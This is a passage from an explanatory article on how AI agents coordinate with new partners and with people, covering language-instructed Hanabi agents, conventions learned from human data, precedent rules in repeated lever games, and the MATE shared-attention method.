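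The instructed agents used the hints they had been told to use, and separate runs remained compatible. With one version of the method, agents averaged 23.77 points in cross-play with the colour instruction, 23.78 with the rank instruction and 23.77 with no instruction. All started from the same kind of level-1 off-belief policy, which probably explains why even the uninstructed runs were compatible.

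Ten people then played one game under each of three conditions.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without an instruction | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden from the person | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown to the person | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

The instructed agents were no easier to play with until people read the instruction. In this experiment, language helped by letting people and agents agree on a convention. There is no sign that it led the agents to a convention that people would have expected without reading the instruction. The sample is small, but the last score is about 9 points higher than the first and 11 points higher than the second.

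An instruction also has to guide the agent during training. When Hu and Sadigh added the language model's preferences to an agent after training, its self-play score fell and it coordinated little better with the instructed agents.

By 2026, language models could turn much longer instructions into working strategies. For example, Chirra and colleagues trained Hanabi agents to stay close to a strategy that GPT-6 Astra had written as code. Without that code, agents trained with the same algorithm averaged 24.43 points when paired with agents from separate training runs, and 4.41 when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows written human conventions. With the code, the first average fell by only 0.3 points and the second rose by more than 17. When models were given the conventions, they could also write code that carried out the finesse, a move in which a hint about one card gets a partner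 to play another.

Written conventions help much less with partners who may not follow them. The table shows the average scores of the models' code before the extra training.

| Model | With the bot: no conventions given | With the bot: conventions given | With imitations of people: no conventions given | With imitations of people: conventions given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
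| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |

The conventions added between 5 and 8 points with the bot. With the imitations, they made little difference and may have lowered the scores of the two Claude models. Even without the text, the models' code did better with the bot than off-belief agents did, possibly because the models could already recall many of the conventions. They earned 83% to 89% of the available points in a separate quiz on them.

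### Choosing a convention from examples

Agents can learn which unwritten convention people follow from examples of their behaviour. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained agents through self-play with a small added reward for matching observed actions. In a traffic game, self-play alone produced some groups that kept left and others that kept right. With the added reward, a new agent needed only twenty observed actions to learn the rule of the group it was about to join, because it had learned how to drive through self-play and needed the observations only to learn which side to use. An agent that copied the same actions without self-play drove poorly.

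A communication game needed more observations. The speaker had 20 symbols for three landmarks, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes. In a third game, the observations led agents to a risky but higher-reward form of cooperation that they never found through self-play alone. The method assumes that the group already follows one stable convention. If half the observed drivers keep left and half keep right, the agent can't learn from the data which side to drive on.

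Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used data from a less uniform group of players. They trained a network to imitate about 240,000 Hanabi games from a general board-game site, then used it to build models of players at different skill levels. Their agent, piKL3, learned to play with these models using the same formula that Hu and Sadigh later used, but here p is the probability that a person would take the action.

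This project also used partial relabeling. The program randomly swapped the five colours in the human games but kept the cards' ranks and positions. The agent could therefore learn that people attach meaning to the newest card, but could not learn any preference for a particular colour, such as red. That suits Hanabi, where the usual human conventions treat all colours alike. In a game where people favoured red, the same step would erase a habit that the agent needed to learn.

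Hu and colleagues tested piKL3 with 56 people, who also played with human experts they didn't know.

| Skill of the person | Number of people | With a human expert | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 17 | 9.12 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 | 18.52 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.14 | 19.29 |
| Everyone, including two newcomers | 56 | 14.54 | 17.18 |

The groups are small, but the pattern makes sense. Experts share conventions from online communities, which help them play with one another and probably confuse beginners. The training games came from a site that those experts seldom use. A simpler agent, trained to play with the original imitation network without using the formula, averaged 16.73 across all 56 people, so most of piKL3's success didn't depend on its refinements.

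Few tasks have 240,000 recorded games, and *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) calls for methods that make better use of limited human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues needed only 30 minutes of human driving data. They trained a network to imitate the recorded drivers, then trained an agent through self-play for about 60 years of simulated driving, penalising it for departing from the network's choices. In traffic replayed from recordings of people, the agent caused a collision in 0.7% of test scenarios, compared with 2.1% without human data. With 30 hours of data, the figure was 0.8%, so the extra recordings did not reduce collisions further.

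Adding human data made some results worse. The agent left the road in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%, and with only 10 minutes of data it had more collisions overall than an agent with none. The replayed cars couldn't react, so the test measures whether the agent fits in with how people drove, but not whether a person and the agent could resolve an unclear situation together.

### What each approach needs to know about people

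All four approaches get their knowledge of people from somewhere, and each can fail when a partner notices different things.

| Approach | What designers need | If the partner is different | Compatibility of separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling only some labels | A list of the labels that people treat as interchangeable | The agent relies on a label that the partner ignores | Complete if one best use of the remaining labels exists |
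| Comparing actions with observations | A description that captures the resemblances people see | The agent sees a match where the partner sees none | 0.37 in hint-guess, but 0.77 among similar-card runs |
| Written instructions | A convention that people know or will read | People who haven't read it gain little | About 23.8 points in Hanabi |
| Examples of behaviour | Recordings of the people whom the agent will meet | The agent follows the recorded group's habits | High in the traffic game after 20 observations |

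Cross-play between runs can't reveal a wrong guess about people. Two agents that both preserve position will match every time, even if everyone they later meet uses colour instead. The dissimilar-card agents in hint-guess were almost perfectly compatible with one another, yet their hints were the opposite of what a person would expect. Tests that use human behaviour check the guess more directly. Hu and colleagues (2022) paired their agent with people, and Cornelisse and colleagues used recordings of people.

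When people rely on different labels, no fixed choice of labels works with everyone. Suppose the ten levers pay the same, 60% of people pull the red one, and 40% pull the leftmost, which is a different lever. An agent that imitates the population by pulling each lever as often as people do matches a person with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. An agent that always pulls the red lever matches with probability 0.6, which is a reason to train agents to respond to a model of people instead of copying it. But the agent that always pulls red never matches the 40% who pull the leftmost lever, while an agent that chose at random would match them one time in ten.

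If the agent knows which group its partner belongs to, it can follow that group's habit and match every time. Written instructions make this fairly easy, since designers can train one policy per convention, as Hu and Sadigh did for colour and rank hints. Designers can do the same with recordings if each person's group is labelled. If the recordings are pooled without those labels, the agent learns to favour the majority's habit and consistently fails to match people whose habits differ.

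## Can partners agree on a choice during play instead?

Partners who favour different labels can still coordinate if they play several rounds and see each other's choices. Their first choices distinguish the levers from one another, and both players can use that difference in later rounds.

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) analyses repeated games between players who are unsure how their partners will choose among equally good outcomes. Goyal and Janssen (1996) explain in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* that the analysis covers players with no common names for their options. Each player must treat options alike until the history of play distinguishes them, and players in the same position must follow the same strategy. Symmetry equivariance places nearly the same limits on a policy. Under these limits, a past choice can become a focal point, which Haller and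 Crawford call a precedent.

### Three levers and two levers

Take three equal levers and two players who can each see which lever the other has pulled. Both pull at random in the first round. Haller and Crawford propose the following rule for the second:

- **After a match,** both repeat the lever. The other two levers still look alike, so the players could not reliably switch together.
- **After a mismatch,** exactly one lever remains that neither player has pulled, and both pull that one.

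The rule works even if the players number the levers differently, because "the lever that neither of us pulled" is the same lever under any numbering. The players match in the first round one time in three and otherwise in the second, so they take 1.67 rounds on average.

After a mismatch, a player could also stay with her own lever or copy her partner's. They miss again if both stay, or if both copy and so swap levers. They would match if one stayed and the other copied, but nothing in the game determines who should do which. The agents that Hammond and colleagues trained with relabeled partners learned to copy, which works because those partners always stay, but two such agents playing together would swap levers and miss again.

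With two levers, a mismatch leaves no third lever to move to. Each player sees one lever that she pulled and one that her partner pulled, so both face the same situation. Their best option is to stay or move with equal probability, which produces a match half the time. They need two rounds on average, but no number of rounds guarantees a match, and about one pair in a thousand would still be unmatched after ten.

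In *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) worked out the best possible results for any number of levers.

| Equal levers | Lowest average number of rounds to match | Rounds needed to guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No guarantee |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | No guarantee |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.67 | No guarantee |
| 7 | 2.71 | 4 |
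| 10 | 2.8 | No guarantee |

Players who try a new lever after every mismatch use up two levers per round. If the number of levers is odd, one is eventually left over for both players to pull, but an even number may run out without leaving a single lever.

With six or more levers, another method is faster on average. After a first mismatch, each player chooses at random between her own first lever and her partner's. They then have a 50% chance of matching in each round, so with m levers they need 3 − 2/m rounds on average to match.

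Ignoring labels therefore lowers the score only slightly in a long interaction. With ten equal levers, players who use this method and then repeat the lever that worked lose an average of 1.8 rounds. Over 100 rounds they earn about 98 points, while players who pull at random every time earn about 10.

Players may even accept a worse result at first to create a precedent. Haller and Crawford analysed games in which players sometimes choose a dominated option early on, meaning one that another strategy always beats in a single round. Suppose two players with two levers gain 1 point for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and either can sit out, which gives both players 0 for that round. Sitting out earns no more on average than pulling a lever at random, and a tiny fee for sitting out would make it strictly worse. But if one player sits out while the other pulls a lever, both can use that lever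 in the next round. If each sits out with probability 1/3, the chance that a round singles out one lever rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the average wait for such a round falls from 2 rounds to 1.5.

### What the players must still agree on

The game that Kuusisto and Rönnholm studied ends with the first match. If play continues, the players also have to stay matched. Goyal and Janssen object that players with two levers can stay matched equally well by repeating the lever that worked or by alternating between the two. One player may repeat while the other alternates, and neither can rule this out from a finite record of play. The two-stage lever game has the same kind of tie between equally good strategies.

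With three levers, there is no tie between repeating and alternating, because only repeating is reliable. The tie returns when players use the faster method for six or more levers. If one first pulls lever A and the other lever B, and they then match on A, both can also identify B, so they could either repeat A or alternate between the two. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need some existing convention to form a new one. That convention can be very general, though. "Repeat what worked" applies to every such game, unlike "pull the red lever", which requires a red lever.

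Even that rule assumes that both players mean the same thing by repeating. Goyal and Janssen illustrate this with players who speak two different languages, in which the names for the options switch places at a certain time. Each player then repeats what she calls the same action and accuses the other of changing. Rearranging the levers between rounds could have a similar effect. If the players matched on a red lever at the far left, one might next choose the red lever and the other whichever lever is now at the far left.

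Some histories of play set more than one precedent. Suppose the first player pulls A and then B, while the second pulls B and then C. Both players can identify all three levers. B is the only one both have pulled, and C is the most recent new one, so either could seem the obvious choice. Kuusisto and Rönnholm acknowledge that players may need a convention to choose in such cases. But they proved that the fastest method is unique for every number of levers except four, and they argue that rational players should therefore adopt it.

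Players can coordinate on identical levers if the players themselves differ in some way. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm show in *Gradual Guaranteed Coordination in Repeated Win-Lose Coordination Games* that two players who know which of them is senior can always match by the second round. If they mismatch in the first, the senior player keeps the same lever and the junior one switches to it. Different levels of patience also work, even if neither player knows the other's. After a mismatch, both keep their own levers until the less patient player switches to the other's.

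Identical programs may lack any such difference. Kuusisto and Rönnholm point out that two computers using the same pseudorandom number generator could keep swapping choices at the same time forever. Copies of one agent therefore need separate sources of randomness.

People seem to handle the two-option problem much as the theory recommends. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey gave each player in a pair two coloured platforms but didn't tell them which platform worked with which of their partner's. After a failure, the pair could succeed only if exactly one player switched. A working combination earned each player 70 points more per round than a failed one, and switching cost 0, 10 or 30 points, depending on the group. Players could choose a probability of switching instead of a definite action. The paper's formula gives probabilities of about 50%, 46% and 40%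 for the three costs, and the players' average choices after a failure were close to these.

The costs made precedents harder to interpret. If a player has just broken a working combination by switching, she could switch back because she caused the failure. But her partner could also reason that it is his turn because she has already paid once. Ballard and Boosey found some evidence that players used such histories to decide who should move. Each player had only two options, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would find the three-lever rule.

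### How MATE lets agents share their attention

In the lever games, players learn about each other only by making choices that count toward their score. People can often agree on a choice earlier by looking or pointing at it. Benintendi and colleagues tried to give agents a similar ability with MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming).

MATE builds on other-play, so during training each agent still sees the task under its own random relabeling. The agent's network turns an image of the scene into an attention map, a grid of numbers showing how much weight the network gives each part of the image. Training then adds two things.

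First, each agent receives its partner's attention map from the previous step as an extra layer of its own image. Since the two agents see differently rearranged scenes, the program translates the map. If φᵢ is agent i's relabeling, φⱼ its partner's and Aⱼ the partner's map, agent i receives

φᵢ(φⱼ⁻¹(Aⱼ)).

This undoes the partner's relabeling and then applies the agent's own. If the partner is attending to the green card, the map highlights that same card wherever it appears in the agent's view.

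Second, a training loss rewards each agent for attending to the objects that its partner will attend to. The program computes this loss as follows:

1. An object detector lists the objects that matter to the task, such as cards or apples.
2. The program adds up each agent's attention over the area that each object covers. This gives pᵢ(e), the share of agent i's attention that goes to object e.
3. It finds the object that the partner attends to most at each step. An object that will next be the partner's main focus in d steps gets a weight of η^d, where η is a number below 1. After scaling to add up to 1, these weights form the target qⱼ(e).
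4. It penalises agent i for differences between its attention and the target.

Over an episode of T steps, the loss for two agents is

L = −(1/2T) Σ qⱼ(e) log pᵢ(e),

where the sum runs over both agents, all steps and all objects. The program multiplies L by a constant and adds it to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss.

In the card experiment, η was 0.9. If the partner attends to card 2 now, to card 4 in two steps, and to no other card, the weights are 1 and 0.81, so the target is about 55% on card 2 and 45% on card 4. An agent can reduce its loss by predicting where its partner's attention is going, and the partner's latest map helps it predict this.

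### The five-card game

Benintendi and colleagues first tested MATE on the game in which two players must pick the same card from five equivalent ones. For seven steps, the players can point at cards without affecting the score, and then each privately chooses one. They earn 1 point for a match and nothing otherwise, so choosing at random scores 0.2 on average.

MATE agents averaged 0.872 in self-play and 0.823 with agents from other training runs. Their attention gradually settled on the same card, which both then picked. The other methods all stayed at chance in cross-play:

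- **Ordinary self-play** produced agents that matched their own teammates but not partners from other runs.
- **Other-play** scored at chance even in self-play.
- **High-entropy training**, which rewards agents for keeping their choices varied, never beat chance in cross-play, however strong the reward for variety.
- **An earlier joint-attention method** by Lee and colleagues (2021) gives agents a bonus for attending to the same places. It produced perfect self-play scores, but the agents had learned private conventions.

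Removing any one part of MATE also reduced cross-play to chance. Without other-play, agents again developed conventions that worked only with their own teammates. Without the partner's map, they did no better than ordinary other-play agents. Without the attention loss, they still received each other's maps but did not learn to use them in a way that worked with new partners.

Other-play could not have done better in this game. Benintendi and colleagues' list of what each agent observes does not include the partner's pointing, so agents without the attention maps had no way to influence each other before the final choice. The comparison with other-play shows the value of adding a channel between the agents, but not that attention is a better channel than visible pointing. The version without the attention loss is a fairer comparison because it had the same channel and still failed.

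The theory of repeated games also sets a higher target than chance. If players could see each other's pointing, they could treat each step as a round of a game with five levers. Kuusisto and Rönnholm's result shows that they could then guarantee a match within three of the seven steps and privately pick that card. MATE agents missed about 18% of the time with partners from other runs and 13% with their own teammates, so most of these failures came from an unreliable way of reaching agreement rather than from differences between runs.

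### Apples and kitchens

Level-Based Foraging is a game in which agents move around a grid to collect apples. Benintendi and colleagues used a 12 × 12 grid with eight apples and halved the usual time limit to 50 steps. Both agents had to collect each apple together. Several apples were often equally good targets, and the agents wasted time when they headed for different ones.

MATE agents scored 0.460 in self-play and 0.446 in cross-play, while ordinary self-play agents scored 0.356 in self-play and 0.229 in cross-play. Other-play narrowed the gap but lowered the self-play score, because each agent tended to attend to its own surroundings and the pair did not settle on the same apple in time. Unlike in the card game, all the agents could see the whole grid, so they could in principle have inferred each other's intentions from their movements. MATE's advantage here is therefore better evidence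 that shared attention helps agents agree faster.

The third test used a layout of OvercookedV2 in which only one agent sees the recipe. The other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 167.6 | 104.2 |
| Other-play | Not stated | 116.8 |
| High-entropy training, best cross-play setting | Not stated | 125.3 |
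| MATE | 143.3 | 132.2 |

The evidence for MATE is weaker in this game. Its cross-play average is 15.4 points higher than other-play's, but the standard errors of the two averages are 3.0 and 10.9, so chance could explain the difference. The gap between MATE and high-entropy training is even smaller. Centring each agent's view on itself seems to have mattered more than MATE. That change had already raised other-play's score from 47 points.

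The agents also had limited opportunity to learn from each other's attention. Each agent received its partner's attention map only for the area it could see itself, which kept the map from revealing the hidden recipe. The two views overlapped in 262 of 400 steps on average, and when they did, they shared about 11 of the 50 cells in each view. During one overlap, the informed agent returned to the pot with an ingredient that revealed the recipe, and the other agent's attention moved to that ingredient.

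### What the attention map assumes

The program translates the maps, which gives the agents a common way to refer to individual objects. An agent can in effect communicate "this card" even though the two agents see the cards in different positions and colours. Designers who shared no labels could not build such a translator, because they could not tell which card in one agent's view corresponds to which card in the other's.

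The lever games make a similar assumption, that a player who sees her partner pull a lever can recognise that lever among her own options. Neither assumption determines which option the players should choose. MATE agents share a way to point at each card but have no shared order of preference among the cards, so they still have to reach agreement during the episode.

A shared physical space can provide this reference. Two people at a table can follow each other's gaze without naming anything. Software agents from different firms would need an agreed format for their attention maps, and each firm would have to make its agent reveal those maps. In the experiments, all the agents used the same kind of network and code and differed only in their random seeds.

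The object detector adds another assumption, because somebody has to decide which objects matter. The agents need the detector only during training, but they learn from it which objects to attend to. If two designers used detectors that picked out different objects, their agents might look for agreement in different places.

Benintendi and colleagues did not test MATE with people. A camera could in principle turn a person's gaze into a map, but people also look at things they don't intend to choose, such as a card they are ruling out or their partner. An agent trained only on other agents' attention maps has had no need to learn which looks signal a choice.

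### When there is no chance to agree during play

Players who choose only once and can't signal beforehand have no history to use, so they need a shared label to do better than chance among equal options. The seven pointing steps in the card game let players avoid this problem only because the steps carry no penalty and come before the choice that counts.

Players who can't see each other's choices get little information to coordinate with, even over many rounds. Goranko and colleagues show that two such players with three options can keep switching in step and never choose the same one, even if one player is more patient than the other. A known ranking of the players still guarantees success, but more slowly. The senior player stays with one option while the junior player tries each in turn, which can take ten rounds with ten options.

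Partners who follow different rules can still fail to match when everything is visible. In the three-lever game, if an agent moves to the unused lever after a mismatch while a person stays on her lever and waits for the agent to join her, they will mismatch again. If she keeps waiting, the agent can match her by copying her last choice, but it first has to notice that she isn't following its rule.

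Players may also lose more from early mistakes than they gain by agreeing. Suppose three levers are worth 1 point each and a fourth is worth 0.9. Players who use the three-lever rule lose an average of two-thirds of a point before they match, so they overtake players who always pull the 0.9 lever only if the game lasts at least seven rounds. If they also lose 10 points for each mismatch, the game has to last at least 74 rounds. Two robots on a collision course may not get a second try after a mismatch, so they need a safe option or a prior agreement.
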